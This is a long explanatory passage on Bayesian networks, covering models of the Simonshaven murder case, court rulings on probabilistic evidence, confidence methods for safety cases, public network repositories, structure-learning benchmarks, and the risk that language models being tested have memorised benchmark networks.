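In 2011 a woman was killed in a recreational area near the Dutch village of Simonshaven while she was out with her husband. The couple had marital problems and lived apart. He said a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious. The trial court convicted him of manslaughter. New evidence then emerged that another man had killed three women in the same area. This man had a map with crosses near the murder scenes, and investigators found pits at some of the marked places, which an accomplice said were hiding places. Nothing linked him to this death, and the appeal court convicted the husband again.

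Fenton and colleagues built their network during a workshop in Cambridge in 2016. Four people spent about 24 hours on it in total. Nobody disputed that the husband was there, so they used the number of people in the wood as the opportunity variable. With 100 people there, his initial probability of guilt was 1%, and with 20 people, it was 5%. The table shows how the probability changed as they added evidence.

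| Evidence added | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Motive and physical capability | 21% |
| Associates say he owned that type of gun; a witness saw a car at the pump station where he may have dumped it | 53% |
| Forensic evidence about the gun | 93% |
| He says they were out walking; a witness saw them making love at their car | 96% |
| Police found no man in the bushes but handled the scene badly | 80% |
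| Evidence about the other killer | 46% |
| The other killer does not fit the husband's description | 74% |

Fenton and colleagues then varied the network's 99 independent probabilities one at a time. Only seven could raise the probability of guilt above 95%, and only two could raise it above 99%, so the researchers call the model reasonably robust. These counts include only changes that strengthen the case against the husband. If the forensic evidence is worthless, the probability of guilt falls to about 18%. If there were only ten people in the wood, it rises to just over 95%. Nobody counted the people there, so a judge who took 95% as the standard of proof would convict or acquit depending on an assumed number.

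The builders also list facts they left out, including that the husband's injuries were much less severe than his wife's and that witnesses said the couple had recently become friendlier. The network treats "credible" as covering both honesty and accuracy, although a visit to the scene suggested that the honest witness at the car park could hardly have seen what he described. Because of these gaps, the difference between the network's 74% and the court's two convictions is not evidence that the court was wrong.

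### Six analyses of one case

Prakken, Bex and Mackor, in *Editors’ Review and Introduction*, present six analyses of the Simonshaven case, which use arguments, probabilities, scenarios or combinations of them. The analysts disagreed about what kind of answer an analysis should give. *An Argumentation-Based Analysis of the Simonshaven Case* (Prakken, 2020) maps the arguments and counterarguments and ends by listing the issues on which a verdict depends, without choosing a verdict. *A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case* (2020) compares rival accounts of what happened and tests how well each explains the evidence. *The Hybrid Theory of Stories and Arguments Applied to the Simonshaven Case* (Bex, 2020) combines scenarios with arguments, and *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities* (Verheij, 2019) gives an analysis of each kind. Fenton and colleagues think a judge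 or juror ultimately needs an explicit probability of guilt.

Each side can also have its own network. In *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging*, Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019) compare models that different people built without trying to make them consistent with each other. Bayesian model comparison gives a model more weight the more probable it made the evidence. If the evidence had a probability of 0.2% under the prosecution's network and 0.05% under the defence's, and both started with equal weight, the prosecution's would end up with 80% of the weight.

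None of this can show whether the husband did it. Prakken and colleagues say the analysts did not have the complete case files and that their probability estimates "have no objective status". Even a confession would reveal little about the method's accuracy, since a forecast of 74% is compatible with either outcome. A retrospective model can show that a small team can model a real case as a network in a few days, which evidence the conclusion depends on, and whether a set of beliefs is coherent. It is weaker evidence that another team would get the same answer. The four builders' first drafts were fairly consistent, but they all used the same idioms, which three of them had invented, and they then met to agree on one version. A proper test of accuracy would need separate teams and many cases in which the truth came out later, for example through DNA.

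### How courts have received Bayes' theorem

In 1991 the psychologist Ward Edwards predicted that trial lawyers would be using Bayesian networks routinely within two or three years. Fenton and colleagues quote this prediction and call it grossly optimistic.

English appeal judges have been wary of uses of probability much simpler than Bayesian networks. In *R v Adams* in the 1990s, the Court of Appeal objected to a defence expert teaching a jury to apply Bayes' theorem. In *R v T* (2010), an expert used a likelihood ratio to assess a match between a shoe mark and a suspect's shoes, relying on uncertain figures for how common such shoes were. The court overturned the conviction and, according to the Open University, was very critical of likelihood ratios for evidence other than DNA. The psychologist William Thompson called the ruling "an inept judicial opinion that creates bad law".

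The next dispute, which the Court of Appeal decided in *Michael Nulty Deceased and Others v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), concerned the cause of a fire. The trial judge had considered three explanations, all unlikely in themselves, and chose a discarded cigarette because arson and an electrical fault were even less likely. The Court of Appeal upheld the result but rejected this reasoning and the idea of giving a past event a percentage chance. A commenter on Understanding Uncertainty's *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)* wrote that the result itself sounds compatible with Bayes' theorem.

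Both sides were partly right. Suppose the cigarette, the fault and arson have relative weights of 3, 1 and 0.5. Something caused the fire, so if the list is complete, the cigarette has a probability of 3 / 4.5 ≈ 67%, however rare such fires are. If an unlisted cause also has a weight of 3, the cigarette's probability drops to 3 / 7.5 = 40%, and the claim should fail. The objection therefore applies to an incomplete list, not to the theorem, but the appeal judges accepted that there were only three explanations.

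In *Re A (Children)* (2018), the Court of Appeal criticised a family court for reasoning with probabilities. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), the latter a High Court judge, replied that the criticism was unjustified and that the laws of probability protect people from unjust contradictions. They do not claim that a Bayesian approach is sufficient, or even necessary, for good fact-finding.

Judges freely use the language of probability. A speech published by the UK Supreme Court (2023) notes that statements such as "more than 50% likely" have become increasingly common in judgments. But judges seldom accept probability calculations, perhaps partly because of how the law treats findings of fact. The Supreme Court of Victoria in Australia explains that once a court finds that something happened, it treats the fact as certain, whether the evidence made it barely more probable than not or almost certain.

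The Netherlands has gone further than England in using likelihood ratios. *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole* (Mackor, 2025) reports that the Netherlands Forensic Institute has used them in its reports since about 2005, including for shoe marks, the kind of evidence at issue in *R v T*. The institute often expresses the ratios in words, calling findings "much more likely" under one hypothesis than another when they are 100 to 10,000 times as probable. It leaves the prior probabilities of the hypotheses to the court.

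Judges often misread these reports as giving the probability of the hypothesis, which also depends on the prior. In an example from Fenton and colleagues, DNA from a crime on an island of 10,000 people matches the defendant and would match one innocent person in 1,000. About ten other islanders would match too, so the probability that the defendant left the DNA is only about 9%.

Mackor thinks the Netherlands is the only country whose courts have ruled on Bayesian models of entire criminal cases. The Court of Appeal in The Hague dealt with one in 2015, in the "Six of Breda" case. Courts have considered the question in four later rulings, but the Dutch Supreme Court has not settled it. In May 2025 an advocate general, who advises that court, discussed how judges might estimate the strength of ordinary evidence for which no statistics exist, such as a suspect buying a little petrol shortly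 before a fire. No court in England or the Netherlands seems to have gone further in 2025 or 2026.

Mackor describes a dilemma over who should build such a model. Judges have the authority to weigh evidence but cannot build networks. An expert can build one, but would have to choose the hypotheses and estimate the strength of every witness's testimony, which is the judge's job and one the expert is not qualified to do. An adviser who helps the judge reduces the problem, though the adviser's proposals could still sway the verdict. Experts also disagree with one another about these models. *A new use case for argumentation support tools* (Prakken, 2020) analyses two such disputes from real court cases.

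### Comparing whole explanations

The American legal scholars Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen argue that fact-finders do and should compare the parties' explanations rather than calculate probabilities. Under this theory, known as relative plausibility, the party with the more plausible explanation wins a civil case. In a criminal case, the court should convict if there is a plausible explanation that includes guilt and none that includes innocence.

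One argument for this view comes from claims with several parts. Suppose a claimant must prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. If the two are independent and each has a probability of 70%, the probability of both is 49%. The claimant would then lose despite proving each part on the balance of probabilities, whereas courts usually find for a claimant who has done so. Under relative plausibility, the fact-finder asks only whether the claimant's whole story is better than the defendant's. A Bayesian can reply that 49% is correct and that a court finding for the claimant is more likely than not to be wrong.

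Prakken and colleagues see less difference between the two views, because asking which story better explains the evidence is close to asking for a likelihood ratio. People also find stories easier to handle than many separate inferences. But the best available story may still be a poor one, which worried the court in the fire case, so relative plausibility also needs a rule for when the list of stories is incomplete.

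The other main objection to networks is that somebody has to invent the priors. Fenton and colleagues answer that judges already rely on such judgements without stating them, and that a written number can be challenged. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, propose that before hearing any evidence, the court should treat the defendant as no more likely to be guilty than any other potential suspect, which they say formalises the presumption of innocence. This works well when the number of potential suspects is known, as on an island of 10,000 people, but in the Simonshaven case it led to a dispute over how many people were in the wood.

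Some objections would remain even with a good prior. A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any. Numbers may also draw attention to the evidence that is easiest to quantify, such as DNA, and away from a witness's account.

### Confidence that a system is safe

In many industries, a company that wants to run a dangerous system must produce a safety case, which combines evidence such as test results with an argument that the system is acceptably safe. The regulator then decides how much to believe the argument. A network can represent the argument, with the safety claim as its target variable and the evidence as variables that the regulator can observe. The posterior probability of the claim is the regulator's confidence in it.

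Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998), in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, built a Bayesian network with a regulator's expert. It has 28 variables and covers only the early stages of a nuclear safety system, up to the specification of its computers. The assessor can normally observe 15 of the variables, such as the designers' reputation and how thorough the hazard analysis looks. The network estimates the adequacy of the specification on a scale from "awful" to "wonderful".

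One variable, the performance of the design process, has five parents with 108 combinations of states, so its probability table needs 216 numbers. Littlewood and colleagues asked the expert which two parents mattered least. With those two fixed, the expert had to supply 54 numbers, and a simple formula adjusted these to allow for the two fixed parents.

They then entered 15 sets of observations, arranged roughly from least to most favourable. The table shows the first two and the last.

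| Observations | Awful | Unsatisfactory | OK | Good | Wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.8% | 85.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Second | 46.1% | 53.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Last | 0.0% | 0.1% | 12.4% | 28.5% | 59.0% |

Between the first and second sets, the manufacturer's checks went from unsatisfactory to good and the designers gained some experience, yet "awful" became three times as probable. Littlewood and colleagues say that an expert who sees such a spike should recheck the tables, to find either a mistake or a surprising consequence of real beliefs. The definitions may explain this spike. "Awful" means that the specification clearly has unresolved problems, and "unsatisfactory" means that it may have problems that are hard to pin down. Better checks could therefore make "awful" more probable by making existing problems clearer.

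An expert might question other odd results in the output. When the manufacturer claimed to have followed design guidelines, the probability of "wonderful" rose by only 0.05 percentage points. Thorough reports from the hazard analysts and the plant's own experts raised it from 26% to 45%.

Littlewood and colleagues describe the network as a first, unvalidated version. They hoped it would make explicit an argument that normally stays in the assessor's head, and the spike suggests that it can. They did not assess whether the expert's beliefs were correct, and nuclear software has too few failures for an easy check.

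### Counterexamples to confidence methods

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve published methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks and most of the rest used Dempster–Shafer theory, which scores the support for and against a claim separately. Most of the proposals rested on a single worked example with a plausible result. Only two had any test with people, one on 31 students and the other a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway repeated the examples where they could, then changed the inputs and looked for absurd results. They found some for nine methods, including three of the five that used networks:

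- One network was supposed to show that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated its hazards. When confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.
- Another network had one variable for how often failures occur and another for how severe they are. It could not distinguish a system with frequent trivial failures and rare disasters from one with frequent disasters and rare trivial failures, although the second was at least 100,000 times as risky.
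- Six methods, one of them a network, let good evidence hide bad. In a Dempster–Shafer example with 21 hazards, support for the claim that one hazard was gone fell from 80% to 5%, and support for the overall safety claim fell only from 80% to 77%.

These faults come from how people built the models, not from Bayes' theorem. In the first example, the system is safe only if the list is complete and the engineers have dealt with everything on it. If the second condition has a probability of 90%, the answer should fall to about 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.09%. But a ready-made pattern that gives a plausible answer with one set of inputs can mislead an assessor when the inputs change. Graydon and Holloway conclude that there is no plausible justification for relying on any of these methods when deciding which critical systems to use.

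### A reply and a network with an error in it

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby accept much of the criticism but say that it does not apply to their own approach to safety cases. Assessors must first check that the argument is logically sound and deal with every serious doubt, and only then attach probabilities. An argument with one claim at 5% probability, or with a hopeless list of hazards, would fail at the first stage.

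This deals with the extreme cases but works less well for moderate ones. An assessor might accept 20 claims as true, 19 with 95% confidence and one with 70%. Averaging them, as Bloomfield and Rushby do for claims that cover separate parts of a problem, gives an overall figure of about 94%, and a reader would notice the weak claim only by checking the individual numbers.

They recommend networks only where claims depend on each other in complicated ways, and they think a person has to design each one. Their example is software that has passed its tests. The tests can mislead if the specification is wrong, or if the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result is correct, is faulty. With their invented probabilities, correct software passes 98.5% of the time and incorrect software 33% of the time. Passing raises the probability that the software is correct from 98.5% before testing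 to only 99.5%.

The 33% does not follow from the tables Bloomfield and Rushby printed. These give incorrect software a 30% chance of passing when the oracle is bad, which would make the overall figure about 14%. All their published results fit if that entry was 86%. The modelling tool would produce 86% if somebody typed 30 and 5 instead of 30 and 70 and it rescaled them to add up to 100%. With the printed value, the evidence from passing the tests would be more than twice as strong. The slip is easy to miss in the diagram, and readers can find it only because they published the numbers.

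They also revisit a safety case for an AI system, in which other researchers had estimated a 48% chance that the developer would detect a new kind of cyberattack, an 81% chance that it would then update the safety case within five days, and a 56% chance that it would take the system offline within a day if the safety claim had become false. Multiplying these probabilities, as with the steps of a ransomware attack, gives about 22% confidence in the whole claim.

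Graydon and Holloway suggested three tests for any such method: whether different assessors get similar figures from the same argument, whether different sound arguments for one system give similar figures, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples but report no results for any of these tests. The third would be the hardest to run, because accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety arguments confidential.

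## Public collections of networks and their use as tests

Few published networks are as easy to check as the one Bloomfield and Rushby printed. *Reusability of Bayesian Networks case studies* (Babakov, Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2025) surveys 147 papers that apply networks to practical problems and finds that only 18% gave enough information for others to reuse the network. Asking the authors for a usable copy worked in 12% of cases. Public collections make up for some of this by providing networks in files that anyone can open. Researchers use these collections mostly to test structure learning, in which an algorithm infers a network's arrows from data.

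### The main collections

The computer scientist Nir Friedman started the best-known early collection at Berkeley so that researchers could reproduce one another's results and compare methods on the same problems. Elidan (2001), in *BayesNet Repository has Moved*, announced its transfer to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Elidan promised a major overhaul, but the list is dated February 1998. The *Bayesian Network Repository* there lists 13 networks, on subjects from lymph node disease to printer faults in Windows 95. The files come in five formats, with incomplete translations between them. Each network has a one-line description, which leaves out who chose the arrows and where the probabilities came from.

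The *Bayesian Network Repository* of bnlearn, Marco Scutari's structure-learning package for the statistical language R, has 31 entries, including all the Hebrew University's networks except one on carpal tunnel syndrome. Five entries are versions or parts of MUNIN, a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle diseases, so there are 27 different networks. All of them come as R files, and those with discrete states also come in BIF, DSC and NET formats. Scutari corrected mistakes, such as table rows that didn't add up to 100%, so a file may differ slightly from the published network. The main list gives each network's size but not the source of its arrows or numbers.

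Leonelli (2024) counted 75 networks in the BNMA repository and 46 in a collection run by BayesFusion, the company that now develops GeNIe. He found that existing collections were often small, with little documentation and irregular updates. His own collection, the R package bnRep, had 214 networks at its release in 2024, and users can export them to other software.

The abstract of the journal version, *bnRep* (Leonelli, 2025), gives 530 networks from 388 publications in 43 fields. But the current version of the package, *A Repository of Bayesian Networks from the Academic Literature* (Leonelli, 2025), from October 2025, has 224, and Leonelli's index of that version lists them by name. The larger figure may include networks that he reviewed but did not put in the package.

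Of these collections, bnRep best records where each network came from. *bnRep_summary* (2025), the table that accompanies the package, has one column for the source of the arrows and another for the source of the probabilities. Entries include data, experts, established knowledge and a mixture. The notes on individual networks add detail. For five networks about farming and herding societies, for example, Leonelli took the arrows and the data from the original paper but calculated the probability tables himself.

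Nafar and colleagues used only 80 of bnRep's networks to test language models. They excluded most of the others for having incomplete probability tables, and also left out networks with continuous variables or more than 50 variables.

### How large the networks are

The usual measure of a network's size is its number of parameters, the probabilities that someone has to supply, excluding the last entry in each table row.

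| Network | Subject | Variables | Arrows | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA | Lung disease | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| ALARM | Patient monitoring | 37 | 46 | 509 |
| MILDEW | Fungicide for wheat | 35 | 46 | 540,150 |
| ANDES | Physics teaching | 223 | 338 | 1,157 |
| MUNIN (full) | Nerve and muscle disease | 1,041 | 1,397 | 80,592 |

All eight variables in ASIA are yes-or-no. Smoking and a recent visit to Asia have no parents and need one probability each. Tuberculosis, lung cancer, bronchitis and the X-ray result have one parent each and need two probabilities each. Breathlessness and a variable meaning "tuberculosis or lung cancer" have two parents each and need four. The network therefore needs 2 + 8 + 8 = 18 probabilities, whereas a full list of joint probabilities would need 2⁸ − 1 = 255.

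ALARM and MILDEW have the same number of arrows and almost the same number of variables, but MILDEW has about a thousand times as many parameters. This is mainly because some of MILDEW's variables have as many as 100 states, while ALARM's have between two and four. If a child and its two parents have four states each, the child's table needs 3 × 16 = 48 parameters. With 50 states each, it needs 49 × 2,500 = 122,500. ANDES has six times as many variables as MILDEW but only 1,157 parameters.

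Gaussian networks don't need conditional probability tables. Their variables are continuous, and each follows a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on the values of its parents. Such a network needs two numbers for each variable (an intercept and a standard deviation) and one slope for each arrow. ECOLI70, a Gaussian network of bacterial genes in bnlearn's collection, has 46 variables and 70 arrows, so it has 2 × 46 + 70 = 162 parameters.

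### How published networks get their arrows

*Applied Bayesian Networks Rely on Expert Knowledge and Scarce Data Sharing* (2026), the largest survey of how people build networks in practice, covers 3,661 applied papers from 2020 to 2025. The arrows came from expert knowledge alone in 48.8% of the papers, from algorithms without expert knowledge in 30.2%, and from both in 7.5%.

Only 129 of the papers (3.5%) gave a working link to their data, and 223 reported bootstrapping, which means rerunning an algorithm on random resamples of the data to see which arrows keep appearing. The survey concludes that researchers should share their data and start from an automatically learned network. Sharing data is clearly sensible, but the case for starting with an algorithm needs other evidence, because counting what people do doesn't show which method produces better networks.

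Judging by the names in its index, bnRep has seven networks about concrete, five about coral and eight about covid, along with networks on oil well blowouts, nuclear waste, real estate, criminal evidence, volleyball and the Beatles. The total of 224 overstates the variety, because 86 of the networks belong to 27 numbered series, often several models from one paper. Most of the source papers date from 2020 or later. A network could enter the collection only if its builders had published enough of it, so bnRep is probably a poor guide to the networks that companies use privately.

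### The standard test of structure learning

With real data, nobody usually knows the correct diagram, so researchers test a structure-learning algorithm on a network whose arrows they already know:

1. Take a published network, such as ASIA.
2. Generate artificial cases from it. For each patient, the computer draws the variables without parents at random from their tables, then draws each child from the row that matches its parents' states.
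3. Give the algorithm the cases without the arrows.
4. Compare the diagram it returns with the original, and count the mistakes.
5. Repeat with new random cases, to see how much the result depends on luck.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) generated 50 datasets of 5,000 cases from each of six bnlearn networks. The smallest networks had five variables and the largest, CHILD, had 20.

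The most common measure of error is the structural Hamming distance, the number of links that must be added, removed or reversed to get the right diagram. In ASIA, an algorithm that misses the arrow from visiting Asia to tuberculosis, adds a false one from smoking to breathlessness, and reverses the one from bronchitis to breathlessness has a distance of three. A blank diagram has a distance of eight, because ASIA has eight arrows. A fair count ignores directions that no data could settle. Three of ASIA's arrows, including the one from smoking to lung cancer, can point either way without changing any independence.

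The two main families of algorithm are constraint-based and score-based. Constraint-based algorithms, such as PC, start with a link between every pair of variables and remove a link whenever the pair appears independent in the data, either outright or given some other variables. They then look for collisions to work out the directions of the links. Score-based algorithms score each diagram and search for the best one. Hill climbing, a common search method, usually starts with no arrows and repeatedly adds, removes or reverses whichever single arrow raises the score most.

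A popular score, the Bayesian information criterion, rewards fit and charges for complexity:

score = log probability of the data − (ln N / 2) × number of parameters

In ASIA, 1% of patients have visited Asia, and tuberculosis affects 5% of them and 1% of everyone else. Among 5,000 patients, about 50 will have visited Asia, and two or three of those will have tuberculosis. The arrow between the two variables improves the fit by 2 to 3 points on average, but its one extra parameter lowers the score by ln(N) / 2, where N is the number of cases, or about 4.3 points here. The algorithm will therefore usually leave out this true arrow, and it would need over 10,000 patients to include it more reliably.

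The problem is far worse with MILDEW. At 5,000 cases, the score subtracts about 2.3 million points for its 540,150 parameters. Even if all 35 variables had 100 states, arrows could improve the fit by at most 35 × ln(100) ≈ 161 points per case, or about 800,000 points, so the score would rank a diagram with no arrows above the true one. A poor result on MILDEW at this sample size is evidence that there are too few cases for such large tables, and is only weak evidence of how well the algorithm searches.

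### What the comparisons found

Scutari, Catharina Graafland and José Gutiérrez compared constraint-based, score-based and hybrid algorithms in *Who learns better Bayesian network structures* (2019). Earlier comparisons had often let each family use a different statistical criterion, so it was unclear whether the search method or the criterion caused the differences in results. With the criterion held fixed, constraint-based algorithms were often less accurate than score-based ones and seldom faster. Hybrid algorithms, which use independence tests to narrow the search and then a score to finish it, were neither faster nor more accurate than constraint-based ones.

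Practice mostly fits this finding. In the 2026 survey, 72% of the 1,106 applied papers that relied on algorithms alone used a score-based method and 17.5% used a constraint-based one. The preference for score-based methods could also be habit, since hill climbing is easy to run in standard packages.

The shape of a network also affects how well algorithms recover it. *Benchmarking Constraint-Based Bayesian Structure Learning Algorithms* (2025) compares three constraint-based algorithms on artificial networks with equal numbers of variables, links and cases. In some of the networks a few hubs have most of the links, and in others the links are spread more evenly. All three algorithms found a smaller share of the true links in the networks with dominant hubs. An algorithm's average score on a few well-known networks therefore depends partly on their shapes.

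That study measured sensitivity, the share of true links that an algorithm finds. The share of absent links that an algorithm correctly leaves out would hardly distinguish good algorithms from bad ones. A network with 64 variables and 63 links has 2,016 pairs of variables, so sixty false links would lower that share by only three percentage points. But false links don't lower sensitivity at all. The structural Hamming distance counts both missing and false links.

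Researchers also use the collections to test software that calculates posteriors, with even less agreement on method. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that bnlearn provides the networks but does not specify which questions to ask, how to obtain the right answers, or how to count a program that crashes or never finishes. Two papers can therefore both report results on ALARM without having run the same test. The 2026 paper proposes a configuration file that fixes these choices in advance. The file selects some target variables by their position in the diagram, such as the most heavily connected ones and those whose removal would split the network in two.

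### Whose opinion is the right answer

Experts drew many of the networks used as the right answer in these tests. The standard test doesn't depend on whether the experts were correct, because a computer generates the data from the network. The network's arrows therefore correctly describe how those data were generated, even if they are wrong about the real subject, such as lungs or wheat.

People who draw networks by hand tend to give each variable few parents, because each added parent enlarges the probability table they have to fill in. *QUITE* (2024), a set of reasoning problems in plain English made from 14 public networks, contains no variable with more than three parents, though this may be partly because the larger networks were cut into pieces. Real systems need not share this limit, so an algorithm that does well on hand-drawn networks may do worse on a system with many weak influences.

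A published network can also contain oddities that don't reflect the real world. One of bnRep's oil well networks, from a 2023 paper on blowouts, has 46 variables. Its documentation lists a thick wall cake (a layer of drilling mud on the side of the hole) as both X37 and X43, and a small gap between the drill string and the hole as both X38 and X44. Unless arrows connect the two copies, the network allows the gap to be small and not small at the same time. If this network were the correct answer in a test, an engineer who merged the copies would score lower than an algorithm that reproduced them.

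The engineer's problem becomes serious when the program being tested relies on knowledge instead of data. If a language model draws an arrow that the expert left out, the arrow counts as wrong, even though including it may be better justified than omitting it. The vets disagreed widely about the signs of swine fever, so they could not all have been right.

The SACHS network describes how 11 proteins in human cells signal to one another. Unusually, its 17 arrows rest largely on biological experiments, which makes them a better standard for testing knowledge than one person's diagram.

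### Data that follow the rules

Artificial cases satisfy the algorithms' assumptions. Every variable that matters is in the table, no value is missing or wrong, and each case is an independent draw from the same network. Somebody has already chosen the right variables and divided them into the right states, a task that took the tuberculosis and COVID-19 teams much of their effort. Real hospital records meet few of these conditions.

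In *Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian network structure learning algorithms with noisy data* (2021), Anthony Constantinou and colleagues tried to measure how much tests on clean artificial data overstate the algorithms' performance on real data. They damaged the artificial data, for example by deleting values, entering wrong ones, merging states and hiding variables. They then ran 15 algorithms on the damaged and undamaged versions, which produced about 10,000 diagrams and took seven months of computing time. They concluded that the clean tests may overstate performance by 10% to more than 50%. Score-based algorithms were again generally better, but a diagram with a higher score was not always closer to the true one.

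The range is wide, and it comes from errors that the researchers introduced themselves. Real records may have more errors or fewer, and the errors may follow patterns, as when doctors order a test only for patients who already look ill. The study is good evidence that clean data make algorithms look better than they are, but a hospital can't use it to work out how much to discount a published result.

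Testing on real data would avoid the guesswork about errors, and the 2026 survey includes an open index of the 129 datasets it found. But the correct arrows are seldom known for real data. Researchers can still check how well a learned network predicts new cases, which is what most users need, though a network can predict well even when its arrows point the wrong way.

### Networks that language models may have seen

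Language models can propose a network's arrows without any data. Researchers give a model the names and descriptions of the variables and ask which ones directly affect which others. The famous networks are a poor test of this because textbooks, papers and software manuals have printed them for decades, so a model trained on those texts can score well by recalling the arrows.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that language models already know some of the public networks used to test them. Nikolay Babakov, Ehud Reiter and Alberto Bugarín, in *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, devised a check for this and concluded that some widely known networks were unusable for such tests. On the others, performance fell markedly as the networks grew. Srivastava and colleagues, in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*,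 found that models were almost perfect on bnlearn's networks but much worse on diagrams from scientific studies published after the models' training data ended.

The models' lower scores on newer diagrams may mean that they memorised the old networks, or that recent science is harder to guess than the link between smoking and lung cancer. Both are probably true to some extent, and the scores alone can't separate the two effects. A more specific test would look for features that only a reader of the original would reproduce. The ASIA network has a variable for "tuberculosis or lung cancer", which its designers added for convenience. A doctor drawing a diagram of breathlessness from scratch would have little reason to include it, so a model that did so unprompted would probably have memorised the network.

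There is less evidence about probabilities. The models that Nafar and colleagues tested may have seen the 80 networks in training. In one control condition, they gave the models only the questions, without descriptions of the variables, and the estimates were about as bad as random numbers. Models that had memorised the tables should have done better, at least for networks with recognisable variable names. This is evidence against wholesale memorisation, but recall of a few famous networks could still have raised the average.

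The variable descriptions that Nafar and colleagues used may have leaked information in another way. GPT-4o wrote them from the papers that had published the networks, and some of the wording hints at a variable's effects as well as its meaning. For example, one description includes the statement that a lack of supervision "may lead to the use of unqualified oil".

Repeating a test doesn't remove contamination. The 2026 study drew 50 sets of cases from each network, and these repetitions show how much the result varies with the data. But if a language model has memorised ASIA, that affects all 50 sets, so the margin of error will look small despite the contamination. The researchers treated these six networks as a complementary evaluation, which seems appropriate.

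The contamination is also likely to get worse. *QUITE* put its 14 networks into ordinary sentences, apparently for the first time, so the training data of later models may include them as prose as well as in technical files. Renaming the variables would hide a network's identity but also remove the knowledge that the model is supposed to use.

The cleanest remedy is to test a model only on networks published after its training cutoff. These are easy to select in bnRep, which records the year of each source paper. But Leonelli last added networks in October 2025, so almost none may qualify for the newest models.
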